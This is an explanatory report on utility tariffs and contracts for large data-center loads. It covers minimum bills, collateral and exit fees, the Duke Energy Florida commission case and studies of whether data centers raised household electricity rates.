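Under an ordinary demand charge, a data center that draws less power than it asked for also pays less, even if the utility has already built for the full amount. For example, a data center that contracts for 500 MW at $15 per kW per month would owe $7.5 million a month at full demand, but only half that if its demand peaked at 250 MW. A minimum billing demand limits how far the bill can fall.

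| Actual peak | Yearly payment without a minimum | With an 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | $90 million | $90 million |
| 425 MW | $76.5 million | $76.5 million |
| 200 MW | $36 million | $76.5 million |
| 0 MW | nothing | $76.5 million |

If the data center uses only 200 MW, the minimum keeps $40.5 million a year off other customers' bills. Those customers still pay the remaining 15%, or $13.5 million, unless the utility can sell the unused capacity.

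A minimum charge guarantees the utility a share of the data center's full bill, but even the full bill may not cover the cost of serving it. If the utility spent $1 billion to serve this customer, it would need $105 million in the first year, at the 10.5 cents per dollar used throughout. The data center would pay only $90 million even at full use. The utility could close that gap by raising the price, but not by raising the minimum, since even a 100% minimum would guarantee only the $90 million. At $15, the guaranteed $76.5 million covers the first-year cost of about $730 million of equipment. Pennsylvania's model tariff therefore lets a utility charge more than its standard 80% minimum when necessary to recover fixed costs.

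### Contract length and the ramp

If the utility writes off the $1 billion evenly over 40 years, it recovers $25 million each year. When a 12-year contract ends, $700 million is still unrecovered. If the data center leaves then, other customers owe $81 million the following year for equipment they may not need. A 20-year contract would still leave $500 million unrecovered.

Longer contracts reduce the balance but require a developer to predict how much computing its tenants will want in the 2040s. Technology companies pushed for shorter contracts in Ohio. A shorter contract is easier to defend when the equipment can serve other customers, as a substation in a growing suburb probably can, than when it stands beside a single rural campus.

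The ramp schedule sets how quickly the customer's contracted demand rises. It keeps the data center from paying for its full demand while it is still filling its first building with servers, but a slow ramp may leave other customers paying for idle equipment. Suppose the contract starts at 100 MW and adds 100 MW a year until it reaches 500 MW in the fifth year. At an 85% minimum, the customer guarantees $153 million over the first four years, half of what it would guarantee at full demand. Other customers cover the difference if the utility had to build everything at the start, but the ramp costs them much less if the utility can add transformers in stages.

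The ramp also makes contract lengths hard to compare. AEP Ohio's 12-year term includes a four-year ramp, which leaves eight years at full demand. Ameren Missouri, the state's largest utility, also has a 12-year term, but it begins after a ramp of up to five years.

### Collateral

A minimum bill is worth little if the customer can't pay it, and the customer is often a subsidiary set up for one project, like the one Meta used in Louisiana. Utilities therefore ask for security, usually a cash deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company.

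AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets collateral at half of the minimum charges over the contract. For the 500 MW example, that is at most $459 million, and lower minimum charges during the ramp would reduce it. A customer posts nothing if it has a credit rating of at least A- and cash of more than ten times the collateral. Ameren Missouri asks for two years of minimum bills, or $144 million for the same contract at its 80% minimum. The *Corrected Non-Unanimous Global Stipulation and Agreement*, a settlement Ameren filed in early November 2025, would let a customer with a strong guarantor post 60% less, or $58 million. Missouri's commission approved an amended version later that month.

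These discounts are the most disputed part of the collateral terms. PECO told Pennsylvania's commission that a customer's credit rating can fall after the utility has waived the deposit, and that the utility might then have to sue for its money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, pointed out that a parent company's guarantee fails if the parent company does. Data center companies answer that large early deposits can block sound projects still waiting for permits, and that cash-only rules raise their costs without protecting anyone better.

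Ameren's settlement deals with part of the problem by recalculating the collateral every quarter and requiring a customer that loses its rating to post more. That helps if the decline is gradual. In a sudden downturn, though, the utility would demand more cash from customers that were already short of it, and several might fail together.

Pennsylvania ties collateral to the cost of the equipment instead of the size of the bill. The collateral covers the customer's own connection, plus its share of any network upgrade from which it gets most of the benefit. So on a $100 million upgrade, a customer with 51% of the benefit posts $51 million, while one with 49% posts nothing. The commission agreed that the majority test was "uncertain, difficult to quantify" and left the issue for later cases, but the definition is still in the model.

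### Leaving early

An exit fee applies when a solvent customer leaves before the contract ends. According to Power Magazine, AEP Ohio lets a data center leave as early as five years after the ramp ends if it pays 36 months of minimum charges. The fee is $229.5 million in the example. With a four-year ramp, three years of the contract remain at that point, so the fee equals the minimum charges the data center would have owed by staying.

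Ameren caps its exit fee at five years of minimum bills, so the fee offers less protection when a customer leaves early. A 500 MW customer that left two years after its ramp would pay $360 million, and the utility would lose another $360 million for the five years the fee didn't cover.

Pennsylvania's fee is either the remaining minimum charges, for one to five years, or the cost of the customer's connection and upgrades minus all the revenue the customer has paid, whichever is larger. The second amount soon drops to zero. If the equipment cost $200 million and the customer pays $72 million a year, that happens during the third year. By then the utility has spent much of the customer's payments on running the system and paying investors, and most of the equipment's cost is still on its books.

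Notice periods reduce the damage when a data center leaves by giving the utility time to find another use for the capacity. Pennsylvania set its notice period at 48 months to match PJM's forecasting, so that PJM doesn't buy generating capacity for a customer that is leaving. Ameren asks for 24 months' notice to terminate a contract and 36 months' notice to decline a renewal.

A customer that wants to shrink rather than leave can often reduce its contracted capacity by 20% at no charge to itself. In the 500 MW example, this removes $14.4 million a year from the guaranteed payments at an 80% minimum.

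Capacity reassignment avoids that loss by transferring unused capacity to another customer. AEP Ohio lets a data center assign up to 25% of its capacity to another data center. If the new customer accepts the same contract terms, other customers lose nothing. But a developer fifty miles away can't use capacity at the original substation. Reassignment would also be hardest during a slump in demand for computing, when utilities would need it most, because many data centers would be looking for takers at once. Ameren would instead sell the surplus in the regional capacity market and refund the proceeds to the departing customer, up to the amount of the fee.

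Contract terms can also conflict with each other. Ameren's November settlement charged double for reductions beyond 20%. Cutting a contract from 500 MW to 100 MW would have cost $432 million, while leaving altogether would have cost $360 million. A customer in trouble would have had a reason to close the site even when other customers were better off if it stayed. Regulators can catch such problems by calculating the charges for several full and partial departures before they approve the terms.

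### Hold-harmless clauses

According to Utility Dive, a hold-harmless clause is supposed to make the customer pay the difference if the utility collects less than it spent to serve that customer. The other terms guarantee only that the customer pays its bill, which may not cover that cost.

The wording determines which shortfalls the customer must cover. Ameren's version, the Cost Stabilization Rider, compares the customer's final bill with what it would have paid at standard rates. If an economic development discount cuts a $100 million bill to $80 million, the rider adds back the $20 million. If serving the customer costs $110 million, the rider doesn't recover the other $10 million, because it compares the bill with standard rates, not with the cost of service.

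Under Ameren's standard rate, large loads initially pay about the same price as existing big customers, 6.2 cents per kWh (Ameren Missouri, 2025). The company has to propose a new division of costs in the first rate case that includes a large-load customer. Until then, the contract protects other customers if a data center leaves, but hardly protects them if the price is too low.

Missouri also provides for the opposite case, in which the utility earns too much. Customers receive 65% of Ameren's earnings above a specified return, and amounts beyond a further limit go to low-income households. The Missouri Public Service Commission's first summary implied that any extra revenue from large loads would go back to customers. Ameren objected that this left out a step, and the commission's *Order Nunc Pro Tunc* (2025) corrected the summary. Since sharing depends on the whole company's earnings,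 customers could receive nothing in a year when data centers paid well but Ameren's other costs rose.

### How common the terms are

*Electricity Rate Designs for Large Loads* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle, examines 55 large-load tariffs. The size thresholds run from 0.3 MW to 150 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. The median minimum contract is 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five years in earlier ones. Individual minimums range from five years in one Entergy Louisiana rate to 20 years in one that El Paso Electric has proposed.

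Of the 18 kinds of term in the survey, eight each appear in more than two-thirds of the tariffs, including minimum contract lengths, minimum billing demand and collateral. Exit fees, ramp schedules, hold-harmless clauses, upfront payment for studies and rules for resizing a contract are becoming more common. Only rules that limit a tariff to a particular type of customer are becoming less common, so Ohio's choice goes against the trend.

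The survey shows that utilities are asking for more, but it records whether a tariff includes a particular term, which is weak evidence that the term would recover the cost. Some tariffs count the ramp-up period as part of the minimum contract and others don't, so a 12-year median can reflect quite different commitments.

Other counts of large-load tariffs range from 25 to 264, mainly because they count different things.

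| Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Halcyon, a research firm, August 2026 | 264 | Filings for data centers, factories and other large customers, both active and proposed |
| DELTa, a public database, November 2025 | 65 | Tariffs and utility service rules, at 57 utilities in 33 states |
| Berkeley Lab and Brattle, 2026 | 55 | A sample taken from Halcyon's filings |
| E3, May 2026 | At least 38 | Tariffs established since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026 |
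| Latitude Media, March 2026 | 25 | Approved tariffs specifically for data centers, in 19 states |

The DELTa figures come from the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026). A count of filings will be much higher than a count of tariffs in force, since it includes proposals that regulators may reject. Anyone citing a total should say whether it includes proposals.

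### Three tariffs compared

The last two rows of this table apply each tariff to the 500 MW contract at $15 per kW per month, with a four-year ramp.

| | AEP Ohio | Ameren Missouri | Pennsylvania model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Approved July 2025 | Approved November 2025 | Nonbinding guidance, adopted April 2026 |
| Applies to | Data centers over 25 MW | Any customer of 75 MW or more | Any customer of 50 MW, or several totaling 100 MW |
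| Length | 12 years, including a ramp of four | 12 years, after a ramp of up to five | At least 5 years, after a ramp of three to five |
| Minimum billing demand | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, waived for strong credit | Two years of minimum bills, with discounts for strong credit | Cost of the connection and the customer's share of upgrades |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges | Up to five years of minimum bills | One to five years of minimum charges, or unrecovered equipment cost if higher |
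| Shrinking the contract | Up to 25% can go to another data center | 20% without a fee | 20% without a fee after the initial term |
| Guaranteed per year at full demand | $76.5 million | $72 million | $72 million |
| Fee for leaving after nine years | $229.5 million | $360 million | At least $57.6 million |

Ameren's commitment is longer because it builds power plants for its customers, while utilities in Ohio and Pennsylvania mostly supply wires. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, made the same distinction when it told the commission that tariffs from states like Indiana were poor models. But wires also last for decades, and Ohio's commission still asked for a 12-year commitment.

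PennFuture (2025), an environmental group, told the commission that five years was too short. Five years is only a minimum, because the model tariff also requires the contract to last long enough for the utility to recover its investment. The customer must also pay up front for upgrades the utility would not otherwise have needed, which leaves less to recover later. Both protections depend on what each utility proposes and the commission accepts, because the model tariff isn't binding until a utility files its own, as the Environmental Defense Fund's *Pennsylvania Regulators Move to Protect Customers from Data Center-Driven Grid Costs* points out.

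### What happened to AEP Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in 2023, when it could not tell which requests were serious. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers were asking for 30 GW (Tomich 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). Once the tariff took effect, each had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys. Those that went ahead had to sign a contract and post collateral.

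| Stage | Demand |
|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | More than 30,000 MW |
| Formal study requests, at 36 sites | 13,023 MW |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

About 57% of the demand dropped out at each stage. A modest fee and a deadline removed about 17 GW, although developers also knew by then what the contract would require. The company now uses the smaller figure for transmission planning, so the tariff determines who pays for new lines and also prevents some unneeded ones from being built.

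AEP Ohio presents the drop as proof that the tariff works. The manufacturers can cite the same drop to support their argument that the 30 GW was speculation and that regulators should not have relied on it to justify special terms, since most of it did turn out to be speculative. But one purpose of the tariff was to screen out speculative requests, and the remaining demand still exceeds central Ohio's 2023 peak of 4,000 MW.

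The tariff's 85% minimum, collateral and exit fee apply to less than a third of the 17,861 MW of data center load that AEP Ohio has agreed to serve. The utility signed contracts for the other 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from a free-market think tank, makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the terms are too strict and will drive data centers to other states. Some of the missing 24 GW may have gone elsewhere, but the queue figures don't distinguish those projects from ones that were never real. If a data center moves from Ohio to another PJM state, Ohio households lose its contribution to the cost of local wires but still pay the higher capacity price it causes across the region. This is a stronger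 reason for neighboring states to adopt similar terms than for Ohio to drop its own.

### E3's test of a 100 MW data center

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a June paper by E3, is the most detailed test of whether such terms protect other customers. CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the paper and reviewed it before publication. The paper models a hypothetical 100 MW data center under Dominion's GS-5 rate in Virginia and compares the data center's payments with the costs it would add for the utility, in 2025 dollars over the life of the equipment.

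They assumed that Dominion had no spare capacity and would buy 60% of the new supply on PJM's market. The rest would come in equal parts from solar, wind, batteries and a gas plant that needed five miles of new pipeline. Assuming no spare capacity is fairly demanding, since a utility that had some would spend less.

| Case | Data center pays | Added cost | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
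| Base case | $836 million | $799 million | $37 million gain |
| Cheaper power supply | $836 million | $670 million | $166 million gain |
| More expensive power supply | $836 million | $927 million | $92 million loss |

The data center barely covers its cost in the base case, and a 5% cost increase would wipe out the gain. The contract doesn't determine which row applies, since that depends mostly on what new power plants cost.

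The contract matters much more if the data center never opens. Other customers would lose $415 million under Dominion's earlier terms but $57 million under GS-5, because the data center would owe minimum charges for all 14 years of its contract. E3 calls this an extreme case, since Dominion could probably find another use for the capacity. It estimates the effect on rates at 0.0042 cents per kWh, or about 4 cents a month for a household using 900 kWh.

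The $57 million loss seems too low for two reasons. The calculation assumes that the customer pays the whole exit fee, which a bankrupt subsidiary would not do. It also counts the collateral on top of the fee, although a utility normally returns collateral once the customer has paid. If Dominion couldn't keep both, the loss would be larger. The household figure covers only one data center. If data centers totaling 5,000 MW failed on the same terms, it would be about $1.90 a month.

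### What the contracts leave out

E3's paper sets aside the rise in PJM's capacity prices, which is the largest cost that data centers have imposed on other customers there. The three tariffs don't address it, because a contract governs only what one customer pays its own utility. ESIG, a research group for grid engineers, lists exposure to market prices as a separate risk from forecasting errors that leave existing customers paying for unused equipment. An Ohio household could be fully protected from the cost of unused wires and still pay more for capacity because of a data center in Virginia.

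The contracts also leave open who pays when the collateral and fees run out. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate asked the commission to rule that customers would never cover a large load's unpaid bills for local equipment, which would leave the loss with the utility's shareholders. The commission did not say who would bear such a loss. It answered that with properly calculated collateral there "should be little or no stranded costs", and that utilities were responsible for reducing the chance of them.

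The advocate's rule would have given utilities a reason to check a customer's finances carefully and refuse a weak guarantee. Under the commission's version, a utility that wants to add to its rate base can accept little collateral to win a customer, then ask in its next rate case to recover any loss from its other customers.

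## Deciding the case before a state commission

A state commission decides whether a utility's tariff or contract takes effect. The process resembles a trial, and its outcome depends heavily on who takes part and what information they can see.

### From petition to vote

Duke Energy Florida's case shows the usual stages. The company wanted approval for a policy and a standard contract covering large loads. Most of the dates below come from the recommendation that the commission's staff filed in October (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

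| Stage | What happens | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The utility submits its tariff and supporting testimony | April 22 |
| Intervention | Other groups ask to become parties | May to July |
| Suspension | The commission keeps the tariff from taking effect while it investigates | June 19 |
| Discovery | Parties send each other written questions and request documents | Through early August |
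| Testimony | Expert witnesses file written evidence, and the utility files a rebuttal | Rebuttal on July 8 |
| Hearing | Lawyers cross-examine the witnesses | August 25 |
| Briefs | Each party argues from the evidence | September 15 |
| Staff recommendation | The commission's staff advises the commissioners | October 22 |
| Vote | The commissioners decide, and a written order follows | On the agenda for November 3 |
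| Appeal | A losing party asks the commission to reconsider, then goes to the Florida Supreme Court | After the order |

Parties make most of their arguments in writing. Under the Florida Public Service Commission's *Prehearing Order* (2026), witnesses had five minutes to summarize their written testimony, and lawyers could question only witnesses whose testimony went against their side. Afterwards, each party could use up to 75 words to summarize its position on each issue and up to 50 pages for its whole brief. A group that wants to challenge a cost estimate therefore needs an expert months before the hearing. The public sent more than 4,400 comments, most objecting to rate increases, but such comments can't replace an expert's testimony.

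Even defending the right to take part in a case can be expensive. Florida Rising, an advocacy group, had to prove that the case affected its members. Duke pointed out that the group had named only three Duke customers among its 1,255 members and had admitted in discovery that none of them paid the business rates at issue. The commissioner in charge of the preliminary stages held a separate hearing on August 17 and let the group stay in the case.

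A settlement can replace much of this process. In 2025 Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility, settled with large industrial and commercial customers but not with the Office of Public Counsel, the state agency that represents utility customers. The commission unanimously approved the deal, which lets the utility collect another $6.9 billion over four years, according to E&E News' *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*. The settlement also created tariffs for large loads, with long contracts and penalties for leaving early, as News Radio 92.3 reported. The Office of Public Counsel asked the commission to reconsider, lost in April 2026, and took the case to the state Supreme Court.

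Staff advice doesn't bind the commissioners. In 2024 staff recommended cutting Tampa Electric's request of more than $400 million by about half, and the commissioners voted against the recommendation, according to WUSF (2024).

### What each party wants

The return on new equipment gives an investor-owned utility a large incentive to build. Florida Power & Light's allowed return on equity is 10.95%, according to *PSC Denies Reconsideration of FPL Rate Case* (2026) by Food & Water Watch, which campaigned against the rate increase. At that return, a $1 billion plant that is half funded by equity earns shareholders about $55 million in its first year. Duke asked data centers to pay in advance only for their connections, and would refund part of that money, so it could still earn a return on new power plants.

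Duke also has a legal duty to serve customers who apply, so it can't simply turn data centers away. A contract that protects Duke from a customer's default is therefore valuable in itself. The dispute is over how far that protection extends to Duke's other customers.

Public counsel wanted the commission to reject the filing, or at least order a rate designed for large loads. Florida Rising made nearly the same requests and also asked for larger deposits.

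The steelmaker Nucor, the fertilizer producer PCS Phosphate and the Florida Industrial Power Users Group supported Duke. Their main condition was that the new terms not apply to existing customers. PCS said that if the commission did extend the terms to existing customers, they should face no minimum demand or exit fee. The three parties' support is weak evidence that the tariff protects households, because the factories would avoid its terms but could share any cost it failed to recover.

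### Senate Bill 484 and Duke's second filing

Duke filed its first version in September 2025, with a separate rate for large loads. Public counsel's expert, Ron Nelson, recommended rejecting it. Duke replied that residential rates had not spiked in parts of Virginia and Georgia with huge data centers (Ritchie, 2026, *Duke points to Virginia, Georgia to defend proposed data center rates*).

The legislature then passed Senate Bill 484 on March 13, 2026. The bill defines a large load as a customer with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 MW. It requires each investor-owned utility to file a tariff that will "reasonably ensure" that such a customer pays its own full cost of service, including the cost of new transmission and generation. Other customers may not bear the risk of nonpayment. Duke withdrew its filing on April 20 and submitted a new one on April 22.

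The second version dropped the separate rate. Large loads would pay Duke's existing rates for business customers (GSD-1 and GSDT-1) until January 2028, when a new rate proposed by the company would take effect. Duke argued that a 2024 settlement freezes its rates through 2027, so existing customers can't pay more before then. If a data center's payments fell short in the meantime, shareholders would take the loss.

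Walt Trierweiler, the public counsel, told the commission that Duke's filing "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). He and Florida Rising had asked the commission in May to dismiss the case. The commission refused in July because deciding whether the filing met the law required a hearing on the facts.

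Duke's freeze argument is correct but has little effect, because the company doesn't expect to serve a large load before the freeze ends. The loss its shareholders promise to cover probably won't occur. Most of the cost would arrive after 2027, when Duke could add the cost of new plants and lines to its rates. The commission would then have to divide those costs, and public counsel warned that other customers could end up paying part of them.

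Florida Rising objects to the existing rate because Duke's last cost study found that the GSD classes pay less than it costs to serve them, while households and small businesses pay more than their share. If a class pays 95 cents for each dollar of cost, a data center that costs $200 million a year to serve adds $10 million a year to what others must cover. The gap would be larger if the data center required power plants more expensive than Duke's current ones.

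Duke's best reply is that it has no such customer yet, that a rate based on actual demand would be more accurate than a guess, and that the law makes tools such as special rate designs optional. But a utility can estimate costs for a hypothetical customer, as E3 did in Virginia, and Duke had already proposed a large-load rate in its first filing. The commission can ask for evidence that the proposed price covers the cost even if the law doesn't mandate a particular rate design.

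### The staff's recommendation

The staff memo of October 22 sets out three options: approve the tariff, deny it, or deny it and let Duke file a modified version. It recommends changes on three points, all of which concern the contract.

| Issue | Duke's position | Opponents' position | Staff's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Existing business rates now, a new rate in 2028 | The law requires a rate for large loads now | Noted in August that the law requires customers to bear their full cost |
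| Customers covered | 50 MW or more of "firm" load, meaning load Duke can't interrupt | Apply the law's protections to every large load | Change the limit to firm load |
| Negotiated terms | Duke may vary "non-material" terms without approval | The commission should oversee every change | Change how the tariff separates material from non-material terms |
| Security | Cash, a letter of credit or a parent's guarantee, depending on credit | Require more | Change the requirement |
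| Connection payment | 100% of the cost to extend service | Add new generation and network upgrades | No position in August |

Because the threshold counts only firm service, a 300 MW data center that takes 49 MW of firm service and lets Duke interrupt the rest would fall below it, although Duke might still build a connection for all 300 MW. Staff had pointed out in August that the law doesn't distinguish between firm and interruptible load.

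The clause on negotiated terms creates a different gap. Duke said it would seek approval to change the terms it listed as material, including the contract's length, minimum bill and exit payments, but would decide by itself whether any other term was material. Public counsel objected that the commission couldn't know what it had approved.

The security a customer posts determines how much of the exit fee Duke can collect. Duke's contract runs for 20 years with a minimum bill of 75% to 85%. At 80%, the 500 MW customer from the previous section would have a minimum bill of $72 million a year. If it left after five years, it would owe three years of minimum bills, or $216 million, plus the unrecovered cost of its connection. The minimum bills for the other 15 years would have totaled $1.08 billion. Florida Rising says the security covers only 10% of the exit fee, or about $22 million of the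 $216 million.

Staff's three changes would make the contract harder to evade, but they wouldn't show whether the existing rate covers the cost of serving a data center. To address that, the commission would have to require a new rate or make its approval depend on one. Duke invited the second approach by asking the commission to include Duke's promise of a 2028 rate in the order.

Denying the tariff outright is also risky because Duke would still have to serve customers who apply. Until it refiled, a data center might get weaker contract terms than the ones the tariff's critics opposed. Denial with instructions to refile avoids that only if the new version arrives before a data center signs a contract. The eight-month limit on the commission's review expires on December 22.

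### Contracts negotiated in private

A utility can also negotiate a special contract with one customer and ask the commission to approve it. State commissions typically review such contracts, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission, but the review can be quick. In 2016 the New Mexico utility PNM requested expedited approval of a package for Facebook that included a special rate, solar purchases and an exemption from the charge that funds energy efficiency. The commission approved the contract and the special rate that August.

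Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* that special contracts can hide subsidies. A utility eager to win a data center as a customer can offer a low price and file the contract confidentially, and the commission often accepts its assurance that other customers won't pay. The shortfall appears later, in a general rate case, where it is hard to trace. They recommend that commissions either require utilities to serve data centers under published tariffs or set strict standards for reviewing special contracts.

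An outsider reading a redacted contract can't tell whether the price is too low to cover the added cost, as it was in the first section's example.

Utilities reply that publishing the price would reveal a customer's costs to its competitors and weaken the utility in its next negotiation. They also say that unusual customers need tailored terms, and that commission staff can read the whole contract. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some terms from the public, but not from the other parties. Florida's rules let opposing lawyers and experts examine confidential evidence after signing a protective agreement, while the hearing stays open to the public. A party can test a secret price this way if the commission holds a hearing.

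Michigan's utility commission approved contracts for a large data center without a hearing. On October 31, 2025, DTE Electric, which serves the Detroit area, asked to supply a 1.4 GW data center in Saline Township for Oracle and OpenAI. State law lets the commission skip a hearing if a change won't raise other customers' costs. Attorney General Dana Nessel wanted a full case because the utility had redacted much of the public version of the contracts. The commission approved the contracts on December 18, relying on its own review of the complete documents.

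The Michigan commission also required DTE to absorb any cost of serving the data center that it couldn't recover from that customer. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate had sought a similar rule for local equipment and didn't get it. But in skipping the hearing, the Michigan commission assumed that other customers' costs wouldn't rise, which a hearing would have tested. The requirement to absorb unrecovered costs helps only if someone later calculates the full cost of serving the data center, and outside experts will find that difficult without knowing the price.

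### Questions to ask about any filing

The documents below are usually in the commission's online docket. If a utility has redacted them, a reader generally has to become a party to the case and sign a protective agreement to see the redacted parts. The last column applies the questions to Duke's proposal as filed.

| Question | Where to look | Duke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What will the customer cost to serve, including new plants? | The utility's testimony and its discovery answers | The advance payment covers the connection but not new generation |
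| Does the price cover that cost? | The rate schedule and cost-of-service study | The existing rate already recovers less than its classes cost |
| Which customers escape the terms? | The tariff's definitions | Existing customers and those with less than 50 MW of firm load |
| What does a customer owe if it leaves? | The service agreement | Duke's costs to date if service hasn't begun; afterwards, three years of minimum bills plus unrecovered connection cost |
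| How much of that is secured? | The agreement's security terms | It varies with credit; 10%, according to Florida Rising |
| Can the utility change the terms alone? | The tariff's special-terms clause and any special contract | Yes, if Duke considers the term non-material |
| Who pays if the money still falls short? | The commission's order and any settlement | Shareholders through 2027; after that, it depends on later rate cases |
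| When will someone check the result? | Reporting conditions in the order and the schedule for the next rate case | Duke promises to propose a new rate by early 2027 |

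## Checking afterwards whether other customers paid

Once data centers are running, regulators can check whether serving them raised other customers' bills. Studies have reached seemingly contradictory results, mostly because they cover different years, places and costs. Watten and colleagues estimate that data centers cut the average household's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, calculate that data centers could raise the average household's rate in Texas by 1.64 cents per kWh by 2030.

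### What a rate increase doesn't show

Average US electricity prices rose 29% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Data centers' share of electricity use more than doubled over roughly the same years, but much of the price increase had other causes. Wildfire expenses add roughly 4 cents per kWh in California. In Maine, repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month. Utilities' annual investment in local distribution networks, which data centers hardly use, grew 160% between 2003 and 2023.

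Unchanged rates also don't prove that other customers paid nothing extra. If a utility's old plants were nearly paid off, its rates might have fallen without the data center, so other customers could be covering some of the data center's costs even though their rates didn't rise.

The right comparison is between what other customers paid and what they would have paid if the data centers had never come. Nobody can observe the second amount, so every study has to estimate it, and the result depends on which costs the study counts. Suppose data centers pay a utility $300 million a year, and the lines and power they need cost $240 million. The utility's other customers buy 20 TWh a year, and the new demand raises the regional wholesale price by 0.5 cents per kWh.

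| $ million a year | Utility buys half of other customers' power on the market | Utility buys all of it on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers pay | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of serving them | 240 | 240 |
| Higher price of other customers' power | 50 | 100 |
| Effect on other customers | 10 gain | 40 loss |

A study that compares only the first two rows finds a $60 million surplus, and no subsidy, at both utilities. A household using 900 kWh a month still pays $1.80 more at the second utility. Both findings are correct, but only the bill difference measures a cost shift in the sense of higher bills for other customers.

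### Comparing states

The simplest studies compare states. A chart by the consulting firm Bates White, which E3 reproduces, plots each state's change in price against its change in demand from 2019 to 2024. Texas and Virginia had the most growth in demand and some of the smallest price increases. In California and New York, demand fell and prices rose the most.

Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), updated in July, extends the data through 2025. E3 summarizes an earlier version. Inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest, including North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska. PJM was the exception, because data centers helped push up capacity prices there. The research firm Rhodium Group describes the same difference between PJM and the country as a whole.

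The national pattern may already be changing. Residential prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 until 2025, when they rose more than twice as fast. In Texas and Virginia, inflation-adjusted prices had been falling but rose that year, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

These comparisons can't establish how data centers affected prices, because prices may also affect where data centers are built. Developers look for cheap power, so data centers may cluster in states where rates would have stayed low anyway. High prices also drive factories away, which reduces demand in expensive states. The bias could go in the opposite direction if the utilities that connect customers fastest also spend the most.

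Watten and colleagues try to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, something that influences where data centers go but has no other effect on electricity rates. They use the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state. Telecommunications companies laid much of their fiber-optic cable along the interstates, and data centers need fiber. The plan predates data centers, so recent electricity prices can't have influenced it.

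The authors first predict each state's data center capacity from its planned highway length, population, economic output, household electricity sales, region and the year. They then test whether households pay lower rates in states with more predicted capacity. They find that 10% more capacity reduced residential rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

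The 6% cut, worth about $9 on a $156 monthly bill, comes from applying this result to the growth in data centers from 2019 to 2024. The estimated effect is half as large when it is based only on data from those years, which implies a cut of about 2.7%, or $4 a month.

The highway plan is a weak predictor of data center capacity. Its F statistic, which measures the strength of an instrument, is 7.8, and statisticians usually want at least 10. For 2019 to 2024 alone, it is 21.6. A test that stays valid with a weak instrument still rejects the idea that data centers raised residential rates.

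That test doesn't help if highways affect rates in some other way. States with long highways tend to be large, with more room for wind and solar farms. Highways also attract factories and warehouses, whose demand spreads fixed costs just as a data center's does. The study controls for population and economic output but can't control for business electricity use, because data centers are part of it.

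A weak instrument magnifies even a small flaw of this kind, because the estimate is the effect of highways on rates divided by their effect on data center capacity. The paper's figures imply that each unit of planned highway length is associated with rates about 4.5% lower. If factories or cheap land accounted for 2 percentage points of that, the estimated effect of 10% more capacity would fall from about 0.4% to 0.2%.

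The highway plan never changes, so it can't be used to follow the same state over time. The main estimate instead compares different states within a region, and lasting differences between those states could influence the result. When year-to-year changes are used, the estimated effect is almost exactly zero, even though the instrument is strong (F = 96.9). The paper's suggested explanation is that savings take time to appear. Another is that the main estimate partly reflects which states had cheap electricity to begin with.

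The data also leave out customers who buy energy from one company and delivery from another. These customers live in states with retail competition, where wholesale prices often reach bills quickly, so omitting them could bias the results in data centers' favor. But they account for only 7% of residential sales, so data centers would have had to raise these customers' rates by more than a third to cancel even the smaller 2.7% cut.

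A more important limitation is that the data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. The jump added about $22 a month for the 3 kW household in the capacity market example, more than twice the study's estimated saving. Data centers caused only part of the increase.

Two of the three authors work at EPRI, whose utility funders benefit from the conclusion that growth lowers rates. The third works at the climate software company Watershed. Their study is good evidence that data centers did not cause a large national increase in household rates before 2025, but weaker evidence that data centers caused a noticeable decrease.

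### Comparing counties

Two studies of counties find higher electricity prices. *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (2026), a working paper by Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng, compares counties where a data center opened between 2010 and 2024 with counties where none did, over the three years before and after the opening. According to E3's summary of the results, prices rose 5.0% overall, 3.6% for households and 6.6% for industry in counties that share a utility with few others. The effect is weaker or not statistically significant in counties that share a utility with many others.

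The authors regard that difference as a measurement problem. A utility charges the same rates across its whole territory, so a cost that arises in one county is also passed on to customers in neighboring counties, and comparing the counties hides it. The result therefore comes from places with small utilities, and the median data center in the study is only 10 MW.

A rough calculation suggests that a 10 MW data center could not have raised prices by 5% on its own. At a small utility that sells 1 TWh a year at 13 cents per kWh, a data center running at 80% of capacity would add 0.07 TWh. For the average price to rise 5%, the utility's annual costs would have to rise by $16 million. Fuel at 3 cents per kWh would account for $2 million of that. At the annual cost of 10.5 cents per dollar of equipment used in earlier sections, the other $14 million would pay for about $130 million of new equipment.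 This is $13 million per MW, more than four times the top of Cappers' range for new power plants.

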